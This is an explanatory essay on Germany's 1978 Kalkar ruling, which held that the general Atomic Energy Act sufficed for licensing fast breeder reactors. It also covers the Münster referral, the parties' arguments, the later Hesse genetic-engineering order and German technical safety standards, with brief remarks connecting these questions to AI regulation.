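# Germany's Kalkar ruling: parliament's duty to decide on nuclear power, and the residual risk citizens must bear

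## The reactor, the lawsuit and the law the Court had to apply

The Kalkar ruling is a decision of 8 August 1978 in which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which tests statutes against the constitution, examined the law under which the country licensed nuclear power stations. Lawyers cite it by its file number, 2 BvL 8/77, or its reference in the Court's reports, BVerfGE 49, 89, and also call it Kalkar I. The case began when a farmer sought to annul the permit for a prototype reactor near the town of Kalkar on the lower Rhine. By the time it reached the Court, it raised two broader questions: which decisions about a dangerous technology parliament must make itself, and how much danger people must accept once parliament has approved it. The federal environment ministry (BMUV) still quotes the ruling in its account of nuclear law, *Constitution and Laws*, and both questions have since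 come up again for advanced artificial intelligence.

### Fast breeders and plutonium

About 99.3 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-238, which is of little use as fuel. The other 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, whose nuclei split easily when neutrons strike them, releasing heat and more neutrons that keep the reaction going. In an ordinary power reactor, water carries the heat away and slows the neutrons, which makes them better at splitting uranium-235. When a uranium-238 nucleus catches a neutron, it turns into plutonium-239, which neutrons can also split. Members of parliament could read about this conversion in the reasons attached to an early government draft of the atomic law, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Drucksache 3026* (1956).

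Engineers design a fast breeder reactor to convert uranium-238 into plutonium. It has no water to slow the neutrons, and its core contains plutonium, which releases more neutrons when struck by fast neutrons than uranium-235 does. Some of these neutrons keep the reaction going, and enough remain to convert uranium-238 in the core and in a surrounding blanket. The breeding ratio is the number of new fissile atoms formed for each one used up. When the ratio is above 1, the reactor makes more fuel than it consumes.

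Breeder reactors had an obvious appeal for a country with little uranium of its own. The Federal Constitutional Court's full judgment, available in Chinese translation as *【快滋生反應器核電廠案】判決* (1978), records that the state government of North Rhine-Westphalia, where Kalkar lies, argued that breeders could supply energy indefinitely, however scarce natural uranium became.

The breeder's drawback was the large amount of plutonium that had to be handled. An operator of ordinary reactors can in principle leave the plutonium inside the spent fuel and bury it. A breeder's first load has to come from plutonium made in ordinary reactors, so somebody must dissolve spent fuel, separate the plutonium, make new fuel elements and transport them to the site, and later do the same with the breeder's own spent fuel. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years. The farmer told the Court that the Kalkar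 reactor needed some 850 kilograms of fissile plutonium to start, and that five kilograms were enough for a bomb of the Nagasaki type. He envisaged Germany with 120 breeders in 2025 and about 300 tonnes of fresh fuel elements transported every year, with countless chances for theft. He said that guarding the plutonium would require police surveillance of the workers, their relatives and their acquaintances.

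The federal government thought this was exaggerated. It pointed out that conventional reactors already running or under construction in Germany would produce about 3,600 kilograms of fissile plutonium a year, while the Kalkar reactor's whole fuel cycle would hold 3,000 to 4,000 kilograms. Outside the planned fuel centre, the plutonium would travel only mixed with uranium, so a thief would have to separate it chemically, and the government considered a terrorist bomb practically impossible. The company building the plant added that a large conventional reactor makes about 220 kilograms of plutonium a year and a breeder with the same power output at most 200.

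These figures are reasonable evidence against the claim that breeders would bring plutonium into a country that had none. They are weaker evidence against the worry about separation and transport, since the plutonium in ordinary spent fuel becomes a target mainly once someone separates it. On that point, the company argued that Germany would reprocess its spent fuel with or without breeders. The United States had just taken the opposite course. In April 1977 President Carter indefinitely postponed commercial reprocessing and announced the end of the American prototype breeder.

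The other dispute was about accidents. The farmer claimed that a serious release at Kalkar would cause 40,000 or more cases of lung cancer from inhaled plutonium alone. The Constitutional Court never had to test that claim.

### The SNR-300 and its first licence

The Kalkar reactor, the SNR-300, was a prototype designed to generate 300 megawatts of electricity, roughly a quarter of what a large conventional plant delivers. The core held mixed oxides of uranium and plutonium, surrounded by a blanket of uranium-238. Liquid sodium carried heat from the core to a separate sodium circuit, which heated water to steam. Sodium transfers heat well and hardly slows neutrons, but it reacts violently with water.

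Marth (1994), in *The SNR 300 Fast Breeder*, a history written from inside the project, shows how much the plant changed as its builders sought a licence. The electricity companies first wanted to build at Weisweiler, near Aachen. In 1970 the official reactor safety advisers called for a site with fewer than 40,000 people within five kilometres, which ruled out Weisweiler, and the planners moved to Kalkar. The licensing experts also insisted that the reactor withstand a Bethe-Tait accident, a hypothetical power surge that blows the core apart. The design had to contain up to 370 megawatt-seconds of mechanical energy, about as much as 90 kilograms of TNT release. The builders had to add a "core catcher" under the vessel to hold and cool molten fuel. Later requirements added protection against the crash of a fast military aircraft and the explosion of a gas tanker on the Rhine.

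In the autumn of 1972 the planners found that the reactor would run at a heavy loss. To save money, rather than for safety, they thickened the fuel rods for later cores and cut back the blanket. This lowered the breeding ratio to slightly below 1, so Germany's first breeder power station would have produced slightly less fissile material than it consumed. Marth writes that this caused a violent debate among the experts and in the press. The price had meanwhile risen from an estimated 670 million marks in 1971 to about 1,535 million in the contract of November 1972.

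German authorities license a nuclear plant through a series of partial permits. On 18 December 1972, North Rhine-Westphalia's labour and health minister and its economy minister jointly issued the first permit for Kalkar. It approved the site and, with some restrictions, the plant's basic concept, and it allowed the first construction work. Construction began in April 1973 and finished in 1985, but the reactor never went into operation.

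### From a farm to the Constitutional Court

Josef Maas farmed about a kilometre from the site. In February 1973 he asked the administrative court in Düsseldorf to annul the first partial licence. (Marth gives February 1972, but the licence was issued ten months after that, so the Court's date is more reliable.) The company joined the proceedings as an interested party. On 30 October 1973 the court dismissed the claim because, according to Marth, the permit violated none of Maas's rights. Suits of this kind often fail on that ground, because a German administrative court considers whether a permit is unlawful in a way that infringes the rights of the person suing, not whether it is a good idea.

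Maas appealed to the Higher Administrative Court in Münster. The case stayed there for almost four years, and by early 1976 more than a thousand people were working on the site. On 18 August 1977 the Münster judges suspended the appeal and referred a question to the Federal Constitutional Court.

German judges who are convinced that a statute violates the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, must refer it to the Constitutional Court rather than ignore it, if their decision in the case before them depends on whether the statute is valid. They stay the case, and the Constitutional Court rules on the statute's validity. Article 100 of the Basic Law sets out this procedure, which Gerhardt (2007), a judge of the Court, describes in *Problems of Legislative Omission in the Federal Constitutional Court’s Case-Law*. Both conditions held in Münster, since the ministers had based the permit on section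 7 of the Atomic Energy Act and the appeal judges thought section 7 invalid so far as it let authorities license fast breeders. An abstract of their order, *Constitutionality of section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act (1978)*, lists their grounds as separation of powers, parliamentary democracy and the rule of law, all of which they drew from Article 20.

So the Constitutional Court was ruling on whether section 7 was valid for breeder reactors, not on whether the SNR-300 was safe or its permit lawful. If the Court found the section invalid for breeders, the permit would lose its legal basis, however good the engineering. If it found the section valid, Maas's appeal would go back to the court in Münster, where the arguments about this particular plant were still open.

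The company told the Court that about 1.2 billion marks had already gone into the project and that stopping it could cost Germany up to two billion more.

### Sections 1 and 7 of the Atomic Energy Act

The Act dates from 23 December 1959, and Maas's case concerned the version of October 1976. Its full title covers both the peaceful use of nuclear energy and protection against its dangers, as does section 1, which sets out the Act's purposes. The 1956 draft listed three purposes: to make possible and promote the freest possible development of nuclear research and peaceful nuclear energy; to protect life, health and property from the dangers of nuclear energy and keep its use from endangering Germany's internal or external security; and to meet Germany's international obligations. According to the reasons printed with the draft, promotion was a main purpose, and section 1 was to guide both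 later regulations and the authorities applying the Act. The final Act kept both promotion and protection as purposes, so an authority deciding on a reactor had to work under both.

Section 7(1) requires a licence for anyone who builds, operates or otherwise holds a fixed installation for producing, processing or splitting nuclear fuel, or for reprocessing spent fuel. Anyone who substantially alters such an installation also needs one. The federal government described this as a preventive ban subject to permission, meaning that these activities are forbidden until an authority allows them.

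The second subsection sets six conditions for a licence. The applicant and the managers must be reliable and qualified, and the other staff must know enough about safe operation and possible dangers. The operator must have the means to pay compensation. The plant must be protected against sabotage and other interference by outsiders, and no overriding public interest, such as clean water, air or soil, may stand against the site. The Kalkar case centred on condition 3. In the English extracts of the Federal Constitutional Court's judgment, *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), it requires the applicant to take "every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology" to prevent damage from building and running the plant. The usual short form is the "state of science and technology". Because this standard changes as knowledge does, a precaution that nobody had thought of in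 1959 could become compulsory later without any vote in parliament.

The 1956 draft required enough precaution that *no* damage could arise, which no engineer could achieve if the rule were read literally. It also obliged the authority to grant the licence once the conditions were met. Under the enacted text, the precaution required depends on current knowledge. The text also provides that authorities may grant a licence only if the six conditions hold, which leaves them some room to refuse even then.

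The authorities had to announce each project publicly, and Danzmann's *The Challenge of Public Hearings as Experienced in the FRG* describes the public hearing as an integral part of the procedure. Section 7 didn't list reactor types or set a separate rule for breeders, so the same few lines covered a conventional plant and the SNR-300. The Münster judges thought those lines too general for a technology with such consequences.

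### Four constitutional rules

The Basic Law doesn't specify how detailed a statute on nuclear power has to be, so the Court had to work that out from four general rules.

The oldest is the statutory reservation, which requires certain acts of the state to have a basis in a statute passed by parliament. In the Kalkar ruling, the Federal Constitutional Court applied it to executive acts that significantly affect the freedom and equality of citizens. For example, a tax office can't collect a tax that exists only in a minister's circular.

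That rule would achieve little if parliament could satisfy it with a single sentence handing the whole subject to a ministry. The essentiality doctrine therefore requires parliament to take the essential decisions itself, above all where basic rights are at stake. For example, a ministry may draw up a school timetable, but the rules on expelling a pupil for poor marks need a basis in statute.

In 1978 this doctrine was still new. The Court had developed it mainly in cases about people whose daily lives were governed by internal regulations. In 1972, in a case about a prisoner's letter that the authorities had stopped, it held that parliament had to regulate the prison regime by statute. A series of school cases followed up to 1977. As Gerhardt summarises them, whether a school decision is essential depends on how intensely it affects the basic rights of those concerned, and each kind of rule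 needs its own test. Accounts of the doctrine often include the 1972 judgment on limits on medical school places, but Gerhardt cites it for a different point, applicants' right to a share in education that the state has virtually monopolised.

The prisoners, pupils and students in these cases were dealing with the state directly, whereas Maas was complaining that the state had allowed a company to do something dangerous nearby. The judges had a test, which was how much a decision mattered for basic rights, but no precedent for applying it to a power station.

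Definiteness requires a statute to be worded precisely enough to guide and limit those who apply it, so that citizens can tell roughly what to expect. Where parliament lets the executive issue regulations, Article 80 of the Basic Law requires the statute to specify the content, purpose and scope of that power. A law allowing a ministry to "make rules about traffic" would very likely fail, but one allowing it to set speed limits near schools for the safety of children would pass. In practice, definiteness and essentiality overlap, because a vague statute leaves the real decision to whoever applies it. The Court said it used similar criteria for both.

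The duty to protect concerns harm caused by someone other than the state. The Court set it out in its first abortion judgment, in 1975, drawing on the right to life and human dignity. The state must protect life against others as well as refrain from taking it. If a factory is poisoning a village's drinking water, for example, the state can breach this duty by doing nothing. This was the natural rule for Maas to rely on, since the SNR-300 belonged to a company. Unlike the other three rules, it raised the question of how much safety a statute has to guarantee when nobody can promise that an accident will never happen.

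On 8 August 1978 the Court held that section 7(1) and (2) of the Atomic Energy Act were compatible with the Basic Law so far as they allowed authorities to license fast breeders. It ruled that only the legislature may decide whether Germany permits nuclear power, and that the legislature had already made that decision, for breeders as well, in the general terms of the Act. In the Court's view, the state must exclude possible harm up to the limits of practical reason, and all citizens have to bear the uncertainty that remains beyond those limits.

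## The view that parliament must decide on each dangerous technology

The appeal judges in Münster, whose referral brought the case to the Constitutional Court, thought that parliament had decided too little. They accepted that the Atomic Energy Act contained a decision of principle in favour of peaceful nuclear energy. But section 7 left the authorities so much room that two state ministers could license a fast breeder, and the judges thought only the legislature could answer for consequences as grave as those of breeders. This reflects a more general view that parliament must decide again when a much more dangerous version of a technology it has approved arrives.

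### How specific a statute has to be

The judges relied on the essentiality doctrine, which reserves essential decisions for parliament. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's summary of their order, they determined what is essential by asking whether a decision directly affects basic rights that need protection, how much it matters to the general public, how politically controversial it is, and how intense the state's action is. In their view, the more strongly these four tests apply, the more specific parliament's own decision has to be.

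A rule on the size of number plates scores low on all four tests, so parliament can leave it to a ministry. The judges thought a breeder scored high, mainly because people's right to life and bodily integrity lets them demand that the state protect them from nuclear dangers. They therefore wanted a more definite plan from the legislature than section 7 offered, because otherwise the executive alone would determine whether the Act achieved its protective aims.

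The government of North Rhine-Westphalia thought this illogical. Section 7 sets the same conditions for every reactor, so it did not see how the same words could be precise enough for a conventional plant but too vague for a breeder. The sliding scale offers an answer, because a statute needs to be more precise when the stakes are higher. An instruction to "take care" may be enough for someone carrying crockery but far too little for someone carrying explosives. The state government's next point was better. It noted that the judges could have argued that an existing condition was inadequate for breeders, or that the Basic Law required an additional one, but had done neither.

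The federal government thought the Münster court had stretched the essentiality doctrine too far. This criticism is strongest against the test of political controversy. If controversy makes a decision essential, parliament's duties depend on how much the public protests, and a decision about a dangerous technology that nobody has noticed yet would count as less essential. The Constitutional Court also refused to let controversy change which branch of the state has the power to decide. The tests of basic rights and public importance don't have this defect, and they're enough to support most of the Münster court's argument.

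### The plutonium economy

The judges' main fear was that the first breeder would lead to further commitments that a later parliament could not undo. Because a breeder depends on reprocessing, energy policy would require a stockpile of plutonium, and the country would give up the option of burying spent fuel as it is. Continuing to reprocess the breeder's own spent fuel would mean transporting large amounts of dangerous material. If a political or economic emergency stopped the reprocessing, the country would have to bury large amounts of plutonium, and every later generation would have to know where it was. The parties called an energy supply built on this cycle a "plutonium economy".

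The judges conceded that the Act's further rules, including some on transport and waste, looked watertight together, but they put little trust in them. They feared that once the country had introduced breeders, the authorities would use these controls merely to react to developments that parliament no longer steered. In their view, parliament therefore had to decide at the beginning, while it could still refuse.

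The fuel centre planned at Gorleben in Lower Saxony illustrates the scale of such commitments. According to Geulen's *Einschränkung des Rechtsschutzes gegen Atomanlagen*, written in 1978, it was to reprocess and bury the waste of 40 nuclear power stations in Germany and elsewhere in western Europe. The plant alone would cost five billion marks and take at least 15 years to build. The operators would close off 12 square kilometres around it. For up to 30 kilometres, nobody could keep dairy cattle, and the population could not exceed 60 people per square kilometre, so that everyone could evacuate quickly in a catastrophe. A later parliament could still have cancelled such a project, but only at great expense.

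However, the planners wanted Gorleben for waste from conventional reactors, with or without breeders. This fits the federal government's reply that breeders changed the scale of an existing fuel cycle rather than creating a new one. Germany already had to find a place for its nuclear waste, and most future shipments would come from plants already running. The operator added that the judges had challenged the wrong section, because section 7 covers building and running fixed installations, while section 4 covers transport and section 9a covers waste. If the irreversible step was the decision to reprocess, an express vote on breeders would have come too late or addressed the wrong issue.

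The state government also argued that the feared constraints could arise only once the country used plutonium intensively, not from one or two prototypes with a small stock. Parliament should therefore be free to allow a prototype and use the experience to decide about further breeders. The operator went further and said that approving a mere experiment was not an essential decision. Politicians would not decide whether to introduce breeders until towards the end of the century, and until then the executive could act on its own authority. If Germany ever gave up nuclear power, breeders could even help by using up the plutonium left by other reactors.

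Maas, the farmer who had sued, thought it wrong to consider the prototype in isolation. He argued that once it was running, more breeders would follow as a matter of course, so parliament had to weigh the long-term consequences beforehand.

The operator's own warnings about money lend Geulen some support. It told the Court that stopping would be very expensive and that even a delay would cost ten to fifteen million marks a month. Cancelling the SNR-300 would also end more than ten years of joint development with the Netherlands and Belgium and make it impossible to continue the close cooperation with France that had begun in 1974. These pressures came from a single unfinished reactor that was supposed to leave every option open. Geulen saw a similar problem for people who went to court. In February 1978 the Federal Administrative Court had rejected a neighbour's claim against the permit for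 excavation work at a coal-fired power station because the digging itself did him no harm. Geulen argued that if judges applied this reasoning consistently, nobody could challenge a plant's dangers until it was finished.

Yet the prototype did not commit the country. *The Fast Breeder SNR 300 in the Ups and Downs* records that the project ended in March 1991, after North Rhine-Westphalia's governing party had turned against nuclear energy and the operator could not get permission to start the reactor. Maas and the Münster judges were right that turning back would be expensive, but wrong if they meant that it would be impossible. The reversal came six years after construction finished, because the state had changed its licensing policy.

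### Surveillance and political freedom

Maas saw the plutonium economy as a question of liberty as well as safety. He expected surveillance around nuclear sites to begin with personal data, possibly extend to restrictions on how people lived, and then spread to other industries. If blackmailers got hold of plutonium, the police might have to restrict political freedom to save lives. An expert who had worked inconspicuously in a plant for years might suddenly attack it, so the authorities had a reason to watch everyone.

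Some of his predictions were much more speculative. He expected a nuclear society to stifle artistic creativity and cause widespread mental illness, which would make its experts more dangerous and lead to even tighter security.

The federal government replied that Germany already protected nuclear material without interfering with people's freedom in this way. Whoever held plutonium had to provide basic protection, and the police supplemented it. After a theft or an attack, the police would respond as they did to a hostage-taking. If the general security situation got worse, the state would have to protect many other targets too, so the government did not consider this a problem specific to nuclear law.

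Neither side could prove its forecast, and the timing of parliament's decision matters more. The Constitutional Court pointed out that the Atomic Energy Act authorised no totalitarian surveillance, so such powers would need a new statute, which parliament could still refuse. But Maas's argument about the prototype applies here too. Members would have much less freedom to refuse new police powers once the country had tonnes of separated plutonium than before it had any. This is a good argument for deciding early, and it doesn't depend on his more extreme predictions.

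### Weighing lives against electricity

Maas's strongest legal argument concerned the safety condition in section 7, which requires the necessary precaution against damage. He said that the Act didn't specify whether the authorities should judge precautions by the probability of an accident or by its consequences, or which consequences counted. An accident may be extremely unlikely and still kill thousands of people. Under section 7, the licensing authority was deciding whether that risk was acceptable in return for electricity. According to Maas, the administrative courts had already interpreted the condition in contradictory ways.

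He thought this mattered because he expected a severe accident at the SNR-300 to cause more than 10,000 cases of bone cancer in addition to the 40,000 or more lung cancers, as well as genetic damage, and to leave large areas uninhabitable for a long time. He also argued that if a country has a safer way to make the same product, the legislature must ensure that producers use it, at least when life and health are at stake. If every method is dangerous, in his view, only the legislature may weigh one against another.

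Maas's projection of about 120 breeders by 2025 deserves less weight. He supported it with a study for the federal interior minister, which forecast some 400,000 megawatts of generating capacity by then, nine-tenths of it nuclear. He was entitled to use the government's forecast against the government, but it is hard to reconcile with his claims elsewhere in the submission that demand for electricity would grow more slowly than officials assumed and that Germany could meet it without breeders.

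The federal government answered that parliament couldn't lay down every safety requirement for a nuclear plant, because members lacked the expertise and legislation was too slow to follow changes in technology. The operator, relying on an opinion by the law professor Fritz Ossenbühl, said that a statute with fixed technical rules would defeat its own purpose, because safety would stay at the level it had reached when parliament passed the statute.

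These are good reasons against putting engineering details into a statute, but they don't fully answer Maas. He wanted parliament to make a value judgment, and that needn't involve much engineering. Parliament could have set the highest acceptable probability for an accident that kills more than a thousand people and left the experts to work out what this required of a reactor's design.

The seventh senate of the Federal Administrative Court gave a more effective reply. In its views to the constitutional judges, it doubted that the referral was right, though it admitted that it didn't yet know enough about breeder technology. If experts confirmed the dangers that the Münster court feared and nobody could prevent them, an applicant could not take the necessary precaution, and the authority would have to refuse the licence under section 7 as it stood. The senate thought it possible that the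 prototype would qualify and later breeders would not. This reasoning greatly weakens the claim that the statute left citizens unprotected. It doesn't answer Maas's complaint about who decides, because officials and administrative judges would still determine which danger is too great.

### What the Münster judges wanted parliament to add

The government and the operator disputed the charge that parliament had never considered breeders. The federal government said that experts already knew in 1959 how breeders worked and how important they might become, and that the legislators had deliberately worded the Act to be open to new technology. The official reasons for section 7 mentioned reactors that produce plutonium-239. Parliament had since amended the Act four times without excluding breeders. It had also granted almost three billion marks for developing them and discussed nuclear energy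 in many committee meetings and debates.

This record makes it hard to argue that ministers pursued breeders without parliament's knowledge, but it is weaker evidence that parliament set safety standards. Voting to fund a project shows that a majority wants it to go ahead. It doesn't establish how safe the plant must be, and a neighbour can't rely on a budget item as a safety rule in court. The reasons printed with a bill in the 1950s also can't show what members would have thought of the dangers known in 1977.

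The operator raised a harder objection for the Münster judges, complaining that they hadn't given even a vague indication of what the statute should have contained. The state government added that a more precisely worded section 7 would not change the dangers of plutonium. In its view, the judges were really accusing parliament of approving breeders too hastily, which was a political criticism rather than a constitutional one.

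The objection is strong. If the judges wanted only an explicit mention of breeders, parliament could have satisfied them by adding one sentence to section 7, without making anyone living near Kalkar safer. The best defence of their position is that the vote itself matters. To pass that sentence, members would have had to debate plutonium in public and openly approve the result, and voters could have held them responsible for it. On this reading, the Münster view is more about accountability than precise wording, and the judges would have done better to say so.

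The federal government offered a compromise in case the Constitutional Court shared the concerns about commercial breeders. The Court could interpret section 7 as permitting one prototype and require a further statute before anyone built breeders for commercial use. Parliament would then have voted at the stage when, according to the government, the real decision would be made. The Court didn't need this solution, because it found the general statute sufficient for breeders as a whole.

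### The Hesse order on genetic engineering

Eleven years after the Kalkar ruling, another court took the demand for an express decision by parliament much further. The chemical company Hoechst was building a test plant in the state of Hesse to make human insulin by genetic engineering, and a group of citizens sued. On 6 November 1989 the state's higher administrative court in Kassel ruled in their favour. The Los Angeles Times' *W. German Gene Plant Blocked* reported that Hoechst had to stop construction at once. It quoted the court as saying that nobody could build or operate such plants "as long as the Parliament does not specifically allow the use of gene technology."

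At the time, Germany had no statute on genetic engineering. In a parliamentary question printed by the Deutscher Bundestag, the Greens described an amended ordinance of September 1988 as the only substantive rule in force. The ordinance, under the Federal Immission Control Act, the general law on pollution from industrial plants, let the public take part in licensing genetic production plants. The research ministry also had safety guidelines, but these bound only federally funded projects.

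The Kassel judges thus had a better starting point than their colleagues in Münster. Maas faced a statute specifically on nuclear power, and its official reasons covered breeders. In the insulin case, parliament had passed a general law on industrial plants, and the provision on genetic engineering came from an ordinance. If only the legislature may decide whether a country uses nuclear power, because this affects everyone's life so deeply, one can argue that the same holds for genetic engineering and that parliament had not yet decided. In this respect, the Hesse order extends the Kalkar ruling to genetic engineering.

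The difficulty arises when parliament has made no decision. The statutory reservation normally restrains the state, whereas a company needs no statute before it starts a business. In *Der Zweck im Gentechnikrecht*, Vitzthum and Geddert-Steinacher (1990) describe the classic liberal model as one in which researchers and companies are free and the legislature sets the limits of their freedom. They also write that even a potentially risky technology shouldn't count as harmful to the community from the outset. On this model Hoechst could build until a statute stopped it, whereas the rule quoted from Kassel required it to wait until a statute allowed it.

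The Kalkar ruling doesn't settle this conflict. The Atomic Energy Act already prohibited reactors without a licence, so the Constitutional Court never had to say what a company may do when no statute deals with its technology. This matters for artificial intelligence because companies mostly develop advanced systems without a licensing statute. A defender of the Hesse order could reply that industrial plants of this kind need a licence too, and that granting one is an act of the state that affects the neighbours' basic rights, just as the Kalkar permit affected Maas's. That would justify refusing licences until parliament had acted. The rule in the newspaper report was broader, covering the construction and operation of any plant that used the technology.

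The order is also hard to reconcile with another part of the Kalkar ruling. Where nobody can know whether a technology will turn out useful or harmful, the Constitutional Court left the assessment to parliament and the government and told judges not to substitute their own. The Kassel judges decided what would happen until parliament acted, which was what mattered most to a company with a half-built plant, even if they could say they were leaving the decision on the technology to parliament. The order extends the Court's rule on who must decide and adds a ban until parliament legislates, which the Court had not laid down.

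The legislation that became Germany's Genetic Engineering Act was already under way when the judges in Kassel issued their order. Vitzthum and Geddert-Steinacher record that the government's bill went to the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, on 11 August 1989, almost three months before the order, and reached the Bundestag on 9 November, three days after it. According to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlußempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Forschung, Technologie und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (1992), members had also passed a resolution on 26 October on the report of their own inquiry into genetic engineering. The order may have made members act faster.

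Supporters of an express decision by parliament hope that politicians will argue about a technology in public before a bill becomes law, as they did in the debate on this bill. Members of the Bundesrat proposed a record 253 changes, and on 22 September the chamber declined to vote on the draft and set out its own position instead. A minister from North Rhine-Westphalia objected that the bill weakened protection by combining it with promotion of the technology. Section 1 of the Atomic Energy Act combines the same two purposes.

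Hasskarl (1994) points out, however, that European Community directives obliged Germany to legislate and limited what the Bundestag could decide. One of them, dated 23 April 1990, covered genetically modified micro-organisms in closed systems.

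## The Court's view that a general statute is enough

The Constitutional Court agreed with the Münster judges that parliament has to decide on nuclear power, but thought it had already done so. The Court's Second Senate, one of its two panels, ruled unanimously. The judges summarized their main conclusions in six headnotes, the official summary at the top of a ruling. The first five concern who has to decide on nuclear power and how, and the sixth concerns the uncertainty citizens have to bear.

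### Parliament and the other branches

The Court rejected the claim that every momentous decision belongs to parliament. That claim is easy to derive from the usual reason for involving parliament, which the Bundestag's research service gives in a paper on the statutory reservation. Parliament is the only state organ that voters elect directly, so it must take the fundamental decisions for the community.

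The Basic Law gives several far-reaching political decisions to organs other than parliament. The chancellor sets the general lines of policy, and the president can dissolve the Bundestag. Parliament doesn't decide whether Germany opens or breaks off diplomatic relations. Members who dislike such a decision can elect a new chancellor or use their power over the budget, but they can't make the decision themselves. The Federal Constitutional Court warned that a right of parliament to decide everything would undermine this distribution of power. It also held that the government and the courts have democratic legitimacy even though voters don't elect them directly, because the Basic Law itself establishes all three branches.

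According to one sentence in the English extracts from the Federal Constitutional Court's judgment, parliament does have priority over the other branches. This must be a mistake, because it contradicts the first headnote and the rest of the passage.

The Court's reasoning implies that the scale of a danger is not enough to require a decision by parliament. On this reasoning, the government may break off relations with a hostile power without a statute, even though this could endanger more people than a reactor does. Parliament must decide on nuclear power because the country needs general rules for it, the Basic Law assigns lawmaking to parliament, and these rules deeply affect citizens' freedom and equality.

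### What the 1959 Act had decided

The statutory reservation once applied mainly to interference, where the state itself took something from a citizen or forbade something. By 1978 the Court no longer limited the rule to such cases. It held that the decision on nuclear power was essential because of its far-reaching effects on citizens' freedom, equality and general living conditions, and because of the kind and intensity of regulation it requires. The same applied to the licensing rules, and the Court noted that a licence affects other people as well as the company that wants to build. Maas's case therefore fell under a doctrine that judges had developed for prisoners and pupils.

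The Court found that parliament had taken this decision for breeders as well. Section 7 names no reactor types, so the Court relied on section 2, which lists plutonium-239 as a nuclear fuel, and on the official reasons, which mention plutonium-producing reactors. In the Court's view, that phrase referred above all to breeders, because engineers build them partly to make plutonium, while conventional reactors yield it only as a by-product. The judges in Münster and everyone else who made submissions had read section 7 the same way.

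They had also wanted a provision showing that parliament knowingly accepted the dangers and irreversible constraints that breeders might bring. The Court replied that the legislature bears political responsibility for all the consequences of its decisions, whether or not it lists them. Nobody would call a road traffic act unconstitutional for not declaring that parliament accepts the risks of traffic.

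The comparison is right that such a declaration wouldn't change what the statute permits. It is weaker as a description of what members knew, because people who pass a traffic law have seen plenty of accidents, whereas the Court itself said in 1978 that nobody could yet foresee what the large-scale use of breeders would lead to. A general statute can authorise a technology whose consequences legislators can't foresee. The Court dealt with that problem by asking parliament to watch later developments rather than requiring a new vote at the start.

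### Why the open terms were definite enough

Section 7 relies heavily on undefined terms. The Court generally allows this and requires less precision where cases differ widely or the facts are likely to change quickly. It readily accepted "reliability" and "necessary knowledge", because statutes on trades and restaurants had long used these terms and officials and judges had clarified their meaning over the years.

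The safety condition was harder because the Court thought that parliament could rarely write down every technical requirement for a plant, even in a field where development had temporarily stopped. In nuclear technology, it would have to amend the statute continually. Parliament may therefore use open terms and leave officials to fill them in, with the courts settling disputes. The Court acknowledged that this makes up for gaps in the legislation.

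The Court found more guidance in the Act than Maas had. It concluded from the protective purpose in section 1 and the conditions in section 7 that the probability of damage must be as low as possible, and lower still the graver the damage would be. This rule sets no threshold for acceptable risk, so two conscientious officials could accept it and still disagree about whether one disaster in 100,000 years is rare enough.

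The Court also considered the authorities' freedom to refuse a licence even when an applicant meets all six conditions. The Bundesrat had asked for this freedom in 1958 because nuclear law was a new field. The freedom conflicted with the Court's case law. When a statute forbids an activity without a permit, parliament normally has to set the grounds for refusal itself, and an applicant to whom none of those grounds applies is entitled to a permit.

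The Court made an exception for nuclear law because the dangers were new in kind and degree, and a situation might arise that the drafters of the conditions had not foreseen. Fissile material was also unlike ordinary private property, because under the Euratom treaty it belonged to the European Community and companies had only a right to use it. The purposes of the Act limited how officials could use their discretion.

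This almost reverses the Münster judges' sliding scale, because the Constitutional Court treated an unfamiliar danger as a reason to leave the authorities more room. But the discretion only lets officials reject a reactor that meets the conditions, not approve one that doesn't, so it is much easier to defend than a general power to decide.

### Three formulas for one pressure vessel

German safety law often refers to technical knowledge instead of prescribing technical details. It does so with three standard formulas, which the Court compared in its ruling. To see how they differ, suppose researchers invent a more sensitive method of finding cracks in the welds of a conventional reactor's pressure vessel, the thick steel container around the core.

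The oldest formula, used in a 1968 statute on the safety of machinery, refers to the "generally recognised technical rules". An official applying it only has to find out what most practitioners in the field think. A new method becomes compulsory once most of them have accepted it. The formula is easy to administer, but it means the law always lags behind the technology.

The Federal Immission Control Act uses the "state of the art" standard, which doesn't depend on general acceptance. An authority could demand a new method while most manufacturers were still using the old one. But it would have to examine disputes among engineers and work out for itself what is necessary, suitable and avoidable.

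The "state of science and technology" standard in the Atomic Energy Act goes further still. The operator must take every precaution that the latest scientific knowledge shows is necessary, even if nobody can build it yet. If research showed that radiation made a reactor vessel's steel brittle much sooner than engineers had assumed, and no manufacturer could supply a better vessel, the authority would have to refuse the licence. The Federal Administrative Court had already interpreted the Act this way in 1972. The drawback is that officials have to take a position on scientific questions when experts contradict each other.

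The ruling left some doubt about when a new finding becomes part of the state of science. *Technische Risiken und Recht*, a collection of lectures by Benda, Joschek and colleagues (1981), contains several answers. Peter Marburger, a law professor in Trier, objected to a colleague's proposal that officials should always adopt the majority view among experts and establish it by social research. He argued that such majorities could easily be manipulated, and that the two more demanding formulas would lose the speed for which parliament had chosen them. In his view, the formulas prescribe how safe a plant must be, so officials have to make a judgment with the help of experts and can't just count them. He still required a finding to be well tested before it counted.

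Dieter Smidt, who headed the institute for reactor development at the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre, was stricter. He wanted experimental confirmation, a degree of consensus among specialists and, for larger changes, a trial in a prototype. These conditions make sense for an engineer who has to make a plant work, but an authority moves closer to the oldest formula as it waits for more agreement.

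In a dispute about the planned reactor at Wyhl, in south-western Germany, the administrative court in Freiburg demanded protection against bursting, which experts had considered for a prototype near a city but nobody had built anywhere. Smidt, in his lecture for Benda and colleagues, called this technically problematic and couldn't believe that the legislature had intended it. On the Constitutional Court's reading, a safeguard can't be left out just because it doesn't exist yet. Smidt's criticism is stronger if he meant that scientists hadn't established the need for this protection, or that adding it might have created new dangers.

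### Dynamic protection of basic rights

The Court gave the open standard a constitutional justification, which it called the dynamic protection of basic rights. It reasoned that an open standard lets people living near a reactor benefit from discoveries made after parliament passed the Act, while rigid rules would be a "regression at the expense of safety". The Court accepted some legal uncertainty where the alternatives were unworkable rules or no rules at all, since both would protect basic rights less well. It expected the uncertainty to shrink as ministries issued regulations and authorities and courts decided cases.

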